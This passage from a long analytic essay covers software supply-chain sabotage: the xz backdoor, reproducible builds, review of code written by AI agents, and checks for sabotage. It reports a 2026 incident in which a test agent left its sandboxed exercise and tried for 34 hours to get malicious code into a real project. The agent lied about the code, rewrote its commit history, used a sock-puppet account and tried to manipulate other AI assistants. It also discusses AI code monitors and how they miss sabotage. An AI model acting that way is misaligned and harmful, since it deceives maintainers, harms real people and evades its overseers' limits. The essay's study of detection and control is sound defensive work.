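Closer reading might have caught one later piece of sabotage. In late February 2024, Tan added a stray full stop to a build file in the public repository, which disabled the detection of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The project's history lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop, and Collin found no sign that anyone had forged a commit. Collin seems to have been more alert to punctuation afterwards, as he wrote "no dots" in a later note on a spacing change from November 2023.

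However, a reviewer who found the full stop might not have discovered the rest. The full stop was separate from the attack on OpenSSH, and Tan could have apologised for a typing error and corrected it.

Collin came closest to the right check with an earlier release, 5.4.5. He noticed that the files in Tan's package had the wrong ownership and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Tan had run the wrong command, but Tan wouldn't admit it. Collin compared the package, which was clean, with his own build, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0, the first release with the backdoor, would have revealed the altered build file, though he might have thought a different version of the packaging tools had caused the difference.

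By then he also had less reason to check. Tan had made the packages for five earlier releases, and Collin later confirmed that all five were free of malicious content.

Trust and overwork explain more of this case than style does. Collin needed help, and Tan's steady work made it seem sensible to hand over tasks. The handover gave Tan the right to merge code and publish packages, which no stranger could have obtained by matching the project's formatting. Style mattered indirectly, because Collin would be unlikely to have promoted someone whose code always needed rewriting, but Tan's usefulness, patience and willingness to do dull jobs probably mattered more.

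Two readers of LWN's *A backdoor in xz* disagreed about whether the trigger would have been better hidden in the repository. mdeslaur (2024) doubted that anyone would have noticed it there, and thought the mismatch between the repository and the package had made it easy to spot. epa replied that a commit would have been more visible, and that the attacker had presumably kept the trigger out of the repository for that reason. The attacker's choice suggests limited confidence that ordinary-looking code would deceive people reading it. The mismatch became easy to spot only after Freund had found symptoms and started looking for a cause.

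Lins and colleagues suggest several remedies, including identity checks for new maintainers, financial support for existing ones and a rule that a second person must approve each change. At xz, Collin would usually have been the one approving Tan's changes, and he was already short of time. The rule also wouldn't have covered the release package unless the project had reviewed it separately.

### Reproducible builds and release packages

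A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, under the same conditions, gets bit-for-bit identical files. Trivial details make many builds unreproducible. Collin couldn't easily reproduce xz's PDF manuals, for example, because each one contains its creation time. An outsider can repeat a reproducible build to confirm that nobody changed the program between the source code and the finished files. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, adds that the records of build tools needed for reproducible builds also make it easier to find out who used a compromised tool.

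Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Tan had altered the source package, and Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised package. Honest people who repeated Debian's build would have got the same backdoor each time, and their matching results might have reassured them.

Reproducibility did help people work out afterwards which systems the attack had affected. The Arch Linux distribution had replaced its supposedly vulnerable xz package with one built from the repository. Patrakov (2024) compared the library in the two packages and found identical program instructions, so either both contained the backdoor or neither did. He concluded that neither did and thanked the reproducible-builds project for making the analysis easy, but asked somebody to confirm his conclusion.

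Comparing the release package with the repository would have been more direct, since the altered build file would have appeared among the differences. But legitimate packages differ from their repositories too. They often include ready-made manuals and configuration files so users need fewer tools to build the program. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, considers this a feature, according to Malka. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), Simon Josefsson describes checking all these differences as "hard and boring work" and would prefer people to spend the time auditing the source code.

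One solution is to make the release package reproducible as well. Anyone can then recreate it from the repository and expect an exact match, so the legitimate extra files no longer hide a harmful one. Malka reports that PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, has done this. However, each project has to set up the process itself, and at xz, Tan made the releases.

Malka proposed a check that distributions could run without the project's help. They would build the program twice, once from the release package and once from the repository, and compare the finished files. Extra manuals and configuration files shouldn't affect the result, but a backdoor should. He tried this on NixOS, a distribution he helps develop. NixOS had used Tan's package because it needs xz before it has the tools to build from the repository.

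The two builds of the affected version were identical. Tan had designed the backdoor to install itself only in certain kinds of package build, and NixOS's wasn't one of them. When Malka changed one setting to meet the condition, the library from Tan's package was 48 kilobytes larger than the other and contained functions associated with the backdoor. His method works only if the checker builds the program in a way the attacker targeted. Debian's or Fedora's normal build would have met that condition.

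Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, argue that developers check build code less rigorously than the program itself. They wrote a 177-line tool that records which files each stage of a build opens, and applied the rule that compiling xz shouldn't open its test files. Without any information about how the backdoor worked, the tool reported exactly the two files that contained the harmful code.

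Pappas and Gazzillo chose this rule after the attack, and a slightly stricter one would have been much less useful. The stage that prepares xz for compiling opens test files for legitimate reasons, so forbidding that would have produced dozens of false alarms. Still, the rule is simple enough that somebody could have adopted it before 2024, and it doesn't depend on how the build code looks or who wrote it.

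Researchers have also compared the compiled programs from successive releases. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 described the differences between a clean and an affected version of xz's library and correctly classified them as malicious. A smaller model classified its own description of the same differences as harmless. The attack was famous by then, so GPT-5's answer may have come from its training data.

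Kokkonis and colleagues instead ran old and new releases on many automatically generated inputs and looked for unusual new behaviour. In ten-minute trials on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases, their system detected 83% of the backdoors on average and raised false alarms on 4.3% of the safe releases. They think it would probably have prevented three real attacks, including those on ProFTPD and vsFTPd, but xz is not one of the three.

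### What distributions had changed by 2026

Shortly after the attack, Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only ten used the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't identify exactly where the code for nine others had come from. The rest used release packages that somebody had made separately, as Tan had.

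Debian has since become much stricter about the later step, from source package to finished program. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. A follow-up message allowed for exceptions, which the team hopes will become fewer.

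The rule was realistic because volunteers had already done most of the work. Sibaud (2026) reports in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* that about 98% of the processor-independent packages in Debian's next release were reproducible (23,371, against 414 that were not). The figure doesn't include compiled libraries such as the one Tan attacked, though Malka found that xz itself was reproducible in all 17 versions of NixOS's package collection he sampled from 2017 to 2023.

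Debian's new rule would not have stopped the 2024 backdoor, because a faithful build from Tan's package satisfies the rule. To close that gap, Debian would have to take more code directly from repositories or confirm that release packages match them. Its tools already supported building from a project's repository in 2024, but some established projects had no public repository. Lins and colleagues quote the maintainer of Postfix, a widely used mail server, who never wanted to share code before releasing it.

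Progress elsewhere was uneven. Bernhard M. (2026), in *What happened with reproducible builds*, described two years of work on the openSUSE distribution and its commercial counterpart. In August 2026, the Python Package Index, from which programmers download Python code, still had no defined way to do reproducible builds. Cannon thinks such a method could work without extra effort from package publishers.

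## Code contributed by AI agents and how it is reviewed

Jia Tan earned the right to publish xz by doing small, useful jobs for more than a year. A coding agent can do many of the same jobs in hours, for any number of projects. Most agents work for people who want honest help, so maintainers mainly face ordinary mistakes in large numbers. But agents' abilities also weaken several of the signs that reviewers have used to judge a stranger's patch.

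### An author with no past

Preparing a pull request used to take enough work to deter people who weren't serious. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort "a natural gating mechanism" and writes that popular projects now face a "slop tsunami". He is an enthusiastic user of AI tools and thinks most people who send AI-generated contributions are trying to help. But maintainers still have to spend time on each contribution, and they were short of time before agents arrived.

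Conforming to a project's style also takes less effort than it used to. An agent can read the neighbouring files before it writes anything, then run the style checker until it reports no problems. Many projects keep a file describing their conventions for agents. A tidy patch is therefore weaker evidence of care than it was, because an agent matches the local style with almost no effort, whether or not the person running it has read any of the patch.

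The measures of oddness from the earlier experiments will probably also be less useful for code written by agents. They score code by how well a language model can predict it, and since an agent's code comes from a language model, even its mistakes will probably look fairly unsurprising, though that needs measuring.

Greg Kroah-Hartman trusted kernel contributors because they would stay around to fix their mistakes, but an agent usually stops when its task ends. The next pull request from the same product may come from a newer model, working for a different person with different aims, so a good record is some evidence of the product's average quality but very little evidence about a particular change. Often a known developer is responsible for the agent's work, and the reviewer can judge that person instead. But the developer's record is a weaker guide than it used to be if the developer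 hasn't read the code.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a smaller, more detailed subset, which covers 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the subset's 33,596 pull requests, or about 65%, so averages over the whole subset mostly reflect Codex. GitHub Copilot wrote 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459.

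The collectors of AIDev recognised agents by their accounts, by labels that the agents' platforms add, and by traces in the commit records. The dataset therefore omits developers who submit an agent's code under their own names and remove the traces. This is no great problem for a study of ordinary use, but it excludes the developers with the most reason to hide an agent's involvement.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev also doesn't separate agents that acted on their own from agents that someone had asked to do the work. With Copilot, a maintainer typically assigns a reported problem to the agent, which then writes the change and opens the pull request, so reviewing it is more like checking work the maintainer requested than judging an unsolicited contribution from a stranger.

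The records are also old for this field. Copilot's begin on 19 May 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then.

### How often maintainers accept agents' work

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a lower merge rate, 61%, among 11,048 closed requests from the AIDev dataset, all in projects with at least 500 stars. Bug fixes were merged less often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 3,225 fixes by four agents, excluding Codex, and found that maintainers had closed 46% of them without merging.

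An agent's acceptance rate can depend as much on which pull requests are counted as on the agent itself. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68% for Copilot, based on 2,194 requests from the same dataset. It counts only closed requests, in projects with permissive licences, that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which leaves out requests that everybody ignored. An acceptance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the requests were selected.

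The fairest comparison with human authors holds the person and the project constant. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues found in later work that maintainers merged Claude Code pull requests less often than ones the same people had written themselves for the same projects. The authors' reputations can't explain this gap, but the kind of work might, because people don't give agents the same jobs they keep for themselves.

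So despite their fluency, agents did not get their code accepted more easily than people did. This doesn't show that reviewers read agents' code more closely, because the code may have been worse, or more of it may have been unwanted.

There is less direct evidence on style. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests that maintainers merged went in without further changes, which is about 46% of all those submitted. The other merged requests needed revision, especially to fix bugs, improve documentation and follow the project's own standards. In 2025, Claude Code followed local conventions well but not completely. An unchanged merge is also weak evidence of conformity, because a busy maintainer may accept working code that departs slightly from the project's conventions.

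Acceptance rates also varied by type of task. Codex's rate for documentation was 92%, and across agents, changes to documentation, build configuration and automated testing were accepted more often than changes to what the program does. These changes may be easier to get right. Still, the xz attacker relied on a change to the build code, so a high acceptance rate is less reassuring for build changes than for documentation.

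### How closely anyone reads it

About one in nine of the closed requests (1,249 of 11,048) had no human comment. The records don't show whether a silent reviewer read the code carefully, which is also true of human authors' work.

Rejections are no better as evidence of scrutiny. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises two studies of them. Ehsani and colleagues labelled agents' rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke the build or tests. Hindi and colleagues found that maintainers had closed most rejected requests without commenting on specific lines. When reviewers did comment, their most common complaint was that the code didn't work properly.

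A project can therefore reject nearly half of its agents' bug fixes while reading few of them closely. A saboteur could easily avoid most of the common grounds for rejection by submitting a harmful change that passes the tests, duplicates no other work and arrives when somebody has time to look at it.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* measures time to a decision, which is as poor a guide to scrutiny for agent-written code as it was in the older studies of human contributors. A further difficulty with agents is that the person who asked for the change may also merge it, and a decision within minutes could mean trust, indifference or a change simple enough to review that quickly.

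Software increasingly reviews code as well as writing it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who found that automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted agents.

None of these researchers knew which pull requests, if any, contained deliberate flaws, so the acceptance rates of 45% and 83% can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would miss sabotage.

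### Labels, responsibility and bans

Projects have responded to AI-written code in several ways, mostly to protect their maintainers' time and their legal position rather than to catch saboteurs.

The mildest response is to ask contributors to declare AI-generated code. Reviewers who see the label know that the contributor may not fully understand the change, and the project can find such code later if a particular tool turns out to repeatedly introduce the same flaw. However, labelling depends on honesty, and a dishonest contributor loses nothing by leaving the label out. It will also stop helping reviewers decide where to look if nearly every change eventually carries it. Kashif and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that developers declare generated code in several ways, though most of that evidence comes from assistants that predate autonomous agents.

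In its documentation, the Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool they used. An agent may not add the sign-off that every kernel patch needs, because only a person can certify that they have the right to submit the code. The person who signs must review what the tool wrote and take responsibility for it.

Requiring a person to sign an agent's patch suits a project that runs on a chain of trust, because it gives maintainers someone they can question and whose later patches they can refuse. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer has read the code. Under pressure to get work done, a person may sign an agent's tidy patch for the same reasons a reviewer approves it, in which case both will have vouched for code that neither has studied.

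Some projects have refused all AI-written code. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted to ban it in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. In June 2025 the developers of QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, decided to decline it too, mainly because of doubts about its legal status. A ban is easy to understand and spares maintainers from arguing about each case, but it is very hard to enforce against code that looks like everybody else's. Honest contributors will obey it or go elsewhere, and the remaining AI-written code will arrive unlabeled. A ban protects against sabotage no better than the Linux kernel's ban on University of Minnesota addresses.

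A project can also restrict who may contribute. In January 2026 the makers of the drawing tool tldraw announced that they would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. This shortens the review queue immediately, and it works no matter how well the code imitates the project's style. But it also blocks the way most open-source projects find their next maintainers, and it doesn't stop anyone who has already gained access, as Tan had.

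### Thirty-four hours in July 2026

The clearest case of an agent trying to get harmful code past a reviewer happened by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents extended the exercise to the real internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers to selected customers for security work, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) sensibly warns against using these counts to compare the models, because AISI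 hadn't shown that it tested them under the same conditions. Most of the actions were also part of a single effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. When its attempts failed, it searched the internet and wrongly concluded that a machine in the exercise used software from a public project. The project's developers had no connection with AISI. The agent sent them a pull request that contained both a working bug fix and harmful code, and spent 34 hours trying to get it merged.

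A bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, altered the visible history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for the first, much as the Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens accounts had supported Tan. It also tried to trick other people's AI assistants. The maintainer closed the request. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and the companies' safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Nobody had told the agents not to involve real people, because AISI had thought this unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. This only partly excuses the behavior, since agents in some other runs broke the rules even though they had what they needed.

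From the project's point of view, this was attempted sabotage. But the agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, by means AISI hadn't foreseen, and nobody has shown that it was trying to sabotage its own user's work. This affects what the case can teach about review. When an agent writes code for its own company, its colleagues have asked for the work and expect to merge it, whereas this maintainer was dealing with an unsolicited offer from a stranger.

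### What caught it

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code, and adds that a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The Hacker News gives more credit to the bystander, "a human who read the diff and said so in public". The accounts are compatible but describe slightly different defences. If the bystander's warning came first, the maintainer only had to take a stranger's objection more seriously than the contributor's denial, and didn't have to notice the flaw unaided.

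AISI's *Incident Report* does not explain what first looked wrong, which would be very useful to know. It lists "caution around AI-generated code" among the things that prevented a worse outcome, so somebody may have been wary of the apparent author before finding anything wrong with the code. If so, the suspicion had little to do with style. The harmful part might equally have been obvious to anyone who asked why it was in a bug fix, as the two lines from 2003 were once the kernel developers looked at them.

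The working fix and the supporting account evidently didn't earn enough goodwill, perhaps because, unlike Tan, neither identity had a history with the project.

The Minnesota researchers' three flawed patches showed little about how often such attempts would fail, and one refusal shows even less. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

Review protected the project, but it didn't alert AISI. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff looked at what the agent had been doing, found the pull request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had started on 25 July. The monitoring was a general precaution and was not designed to watch the agents as they worked.

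The traffic's destination therefore triggered AISI's alarm, and would have done so however innocent the code looked. The same monitoring would not have flagged an equally harmful change submitted over an ordinary connection, through an account the agent was supposed to use.

The institute has since promised tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 old records, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that people had missed.

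### The October investigations

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026, both of which focus more on the agent's behaviour than on the reviewers'. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs out of 43 and the missing safeguards. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had failed to act as its developers intended.

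During the incident, Mythos 5 often described the real people it was dealing with as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested whether Mythos 5 had known they were real by replaying the incident with different information.

An agent that works for many hours periodically replaces its history with a summary to stay within the model's limit on text. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program generated the responses, so the model couldn't reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

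Once about four statements had been added to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Of the seven models compared, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked when it would have called the attack harmful.

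Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but plenty of human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it was caused by training that rewards finishing the task, though they acknowledge their evidence for the cause is indirect.

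In a second experiment, the researchers tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a security exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise, and what reasons it gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
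| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

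These rates measure attempts, and because the maintainers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real maintainers would have accepted the code. The two zeros also have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might get further.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer Claude models may be due to better training, or the models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. They considered the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment,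 which seems right on this evidence.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly labeled the responses it was getting as fabricated, so its 32% figure might overestimate what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets weren't real, and it was wrong about that in July.

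## Detecting sabotaged agent code and testing the detection

Claude models do a lot of the coding at Anthropic. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how it checks changes to its shared code. People review changes before they are merged, and a Claude model also checks them for common errors, obvious security flaws and any mismatch between what a change is meant to do and what it does. For some infrastructure code, automatic tests also check that a change hasn't broken a security rule, such as a ban on traffic between two machines.

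If an agent wrote a harmful change, the traffic test would give the same result whether the code was in perfect house style or badly formatted, but the style might affect the judgment of the human reviewer and the Claude model. Other checks similarly differ in whether style can affect their results.

| Check | What it examines | Could ordinary-looking code affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The code and the author's description | Yes |
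| AI review | The code and the author's description | Probably |
| Oddness scores | How predictable the text is | Yes, since they measure nothing else |
| Static analysis | The structure of the program | Rarely |
| Tests | What the program does with the inputs tried | No |
| Proofs | What the program can do with any input covered | No |
| Comparison of builds | Whether the finished files match the source | No |

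A saboteur can't get past the checks marked "no" in the last column just by learning a project's conventions, but these checks can still miss sabotage. A test covers only the inputs someone tried, and the alert that led UK AISI to the malicious pull request in July 2026 depended on an unusual network connection.

### Automated reviewers

Unlike a busy maintainer, an AI reviewer can read every change. A company can also tell it to focus on security every time, an instruction that greatly helped the human reviewers studied by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues. Anthropic's instruction to look for a mismatch between purpose and effect also seems well chosen, because such a mismatch exposed the two lines in the 2003 kernel attempt.

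The accuracy of these reviewers is much harder to determine. Claude has found bugs in open-source libraries that had gone unnoticed for years, so it can evidently find flaws that people and older tools miss. But a list of discoveries doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs it missed. It doesn't give a false-positive rate either. Kokkonis and colleagues measured both rates for their backdoor detector, but it runs programs rather than reading the code as a reviewer would.

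The reviewer may also be less capable than the author. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated reviewer was based on Claude Opus 4.6, while the company was using the considerably more capable Claude Mythos Preview for coding. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a weaker model can still be useful. But its success in reviewing older models' code may not carry over to code written by a more capable model.

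Automated reviewers can also be swayed by an author's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

### What a proof covers

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. In formal verification, someone first states a property of the program in exact mathematical terms. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program has this property for every permitted input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof, however neat the formatting, and the model has to try again.

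Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem.

The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, the free testing service that Jia Tan had asked to switch off an xz feature. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that the service uses to feed data into a library. They address whether each program finishes normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors.

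Ordinary testing can't offer this kind of guarantee, because it reveals a memory error only if a test triggers it. A proof that a program never makes such an error covers every permitted input. Requiring such a proof would even catch the contest entries that misused memory only on election day, provided that the proof had to hold for every date.

But a program can miscount votes or let in an intruder without crashing, so the proofs for the 123 libraries do not rule out backdoors in general. Much depends on which property is proved, even for a simple function. The brightness function from the first section should return the requested level, or the maximum if the request is too high.

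| Properties proved | A faulty function that still satisfies them |
|---|---|
| The result never exceeds the maximum | One that always returns zero |
| The same, and any permitted request comes back unchanged | One that returns zero when the request is too high |
| Both of these, and any excessive request gives the maximum | None, as far as the result is concerned |

A function that always returns zero would leave the screen dark, but a proof that it has the first property would still be valid. Even together, the three properties concern only the function's return value, so they don't exclude a function that returns the right value and also deletes a file.

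Proofs therefore still need a careful reader, but that person reads the stated property instead of the code. They must decide whether the property is the one that matters, especially if the same agent wrote the property, the code and the proof. A complete set of properties for a large program may be long and hard to understand, so narrow security rules are more practical. For example, a rule that the kernel's waiting function must never change a user's identity would have excluded the 2003 backdoor, and a reviewer could understand that rule without studying the function.

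A proof is also useful only if users receive the program it describes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports on an industry meeting in March 2025 where one participant said that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots". Some participants thought reproducible builds were achievable with enough work, while others didn't see the value in getting the same output twice. That doubt is reasonable if the source package is already compromised, as it was with xz. Participants also suggested automatically comparing each build with earlier ones, but they expected that an experienced developer would still have to judge which differences mattered.

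### Malice, error and a contributor's record

At the same meeting, 18 practitioners from 17 organisations discussed malicious commits. They agreed that reviewers can infer intent only from what a commit does, and that accidental and deliberate flaws can do the same damage. Some therefore assume that any commit might be malicious, whoever wrote it.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies. The participants also found intent hard to establish, because an author can pass off a well-known weakness as a mistake. They were more confident that they could recognise bad coding practice or obfuscated code, but neither skill helps much against underhanded code.

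One participant thought that nobody was really reviewing open-source code, and that users should examine either the changes or the people making them. Others said that people who buy commercial software usually know the vendor but can't see how the software was made, whereas open-source users can see the work but may not know who did it. A company that uses its own coding agents is in a better position than either group because it knows which model it is running and can record the commands the model issues.

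Somebody at the industry meeting argued that a single commit reveals little about a contributor's intent and that their whole history reveals more. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* applies this idea to xz, using the project's commits, issues and mailing-list messages to look for changes in Tan's behaviour over time.

Tan changed an average of about 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, compared with about 47 for Lasse Collin. Tan's influence on the codebase grew before the attack, and the final malicious changes came at unusual hours. The researchers also sorted Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone. The messages separated best into two groups, which might mean that two people used the account.

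None of these signs would have justified an accusation. The averages for changed lines vary enormously between files, so a few very large changes could account for much of the difference, and Tan also handled many translations. The researchers point out that Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours too. One person can write in two styles, such as when announcing a release and when answering a complaint. The researchers also knew who the attacker was before they started. A fairer test would apply the same measures to hundreds of honest contributors and count how many looked at least as strange as Tan.

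The paper proposes using developers' unusual behaviour to choose which parts of a program to test intensively, rather than to identify saboteurs. This seems sensible, because an honest developer who keeps odd hours would then cause some unnecessary testing but wouldn't face an accusation.

Investigators studying an agent in this way may have far more material than they had on Tan, because the same model may do thousands of jobs in a week. But they can't learn anything from its working hours, and a new version may behave differently from the old one while using the same account.

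### Why most alarms are false

Sabotage is presumably rare, so even a good check looks bad in use. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes, five of which are sabotaged, and a check detects 80% of the sabotaged changes with a false-positive rate of 2%. It would flag four sabotaged changes and about 200 that were not sabotaged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 4 | 1 | 5 |
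| Harmless | 200 | 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | 204 | 9,796 | 10,000 |

The check catches four of the five sabotaged changes but also raises about 200 false alarms. Only four of its 204 flags are right, or about 2%. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all changes that are in fact sabotaged), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

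The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a change was sabotaged from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 51. A reviewer who can study only 204 changes would do far better with the flagged ones than with a random selection. But this reviewer will typically go through dozens of false alarms before seeing a real case, and may well have stopped taking the flags seriously by then. Participants at the government meeting compared the output of their security tools to a firehose. They suspected that toolmakers have an incentive to report too much, because a tool that reports a lot seems valuable.

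Catching all five sabotaged changes instead of four, with the same false-positive rate, would raise the share of correct flags to only 2.4%. Reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% while still catching four would raise that share to 29%, because there would be only about ten false alarms. A detection rate published without a false-positive rate is therefore of little use for judging whether a check is usable.

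Tests with an artificial mix of changes can also be misleading. The original check, run on 50 sabotaged changes and 50 harmless ones, would typically raise 40 correct flags and one false alarm. About 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 2% in the example above, even though the check is the same. Kokkonis and colleagues also used an even split. Their detection rate of 83% and false-positive rate of 4.3% are sound measurements, but at a base rate of 5 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of their system's flags would be right.

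A second check can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about three sabotaged changes and four harmless ones would fail both. But a project that acted only on changes that failed both checks would miss about two of the five sabotaged changes. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two AI reviewers may well flag the same harmless code and miss the same harmful code, especially if they are closely related models. Wheeler's study of simple checks suggested that a reader and a test are less likely to share their mistakes.

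Nobody knows the real base rate of sabotage by agents. Anthropic reports that automated monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about getting round an obstacle, or trying to hide it, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. That figure counts only what the monitoring caught, and the behaviour wasn't necessarily sabotage. But if sabotage were that rare, the check in the example would raise about 12,500 false alarms for each case it caught. The rate could also jump when a company switches models, because a fault in one model may affect all the work it does.

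Some of the 200 false alarms would flag unintentional but dangerous bugs, which are useful to find even though they aren't sabotage. A project may therefore get more out of a tool designed to find flaws than one designed to identify malice, even if both flag the same changes.

### Reading the results of a control evaluation

A control evaluation tests whether oversight would catch an AI system that was trying to do harm, not whether the system would try. Anthropic's risk report also separates these questions, assessing how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. For the risk that a model might plant backdoors in code, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring and other security measures and partly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to do it.

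The results of a control evaluation are easy to overinterpret. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study showing that one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. The history of code review suggests several other reasons for caution.

Whether reviewers expect sabotage matters a great deal. The contest judges expected it, unlike the kernel developers who received the hypocrite commits. If reviewers know an evaluation's purpose, the detection rate is probably higher than it would be in routine review. The same applies to an automated reviewer told to look for a backdoor, unless it will get the same instructions in daily use. But even a specific warning doesn't guarantee detection, as the first experiment by Braz and colleagues showed.

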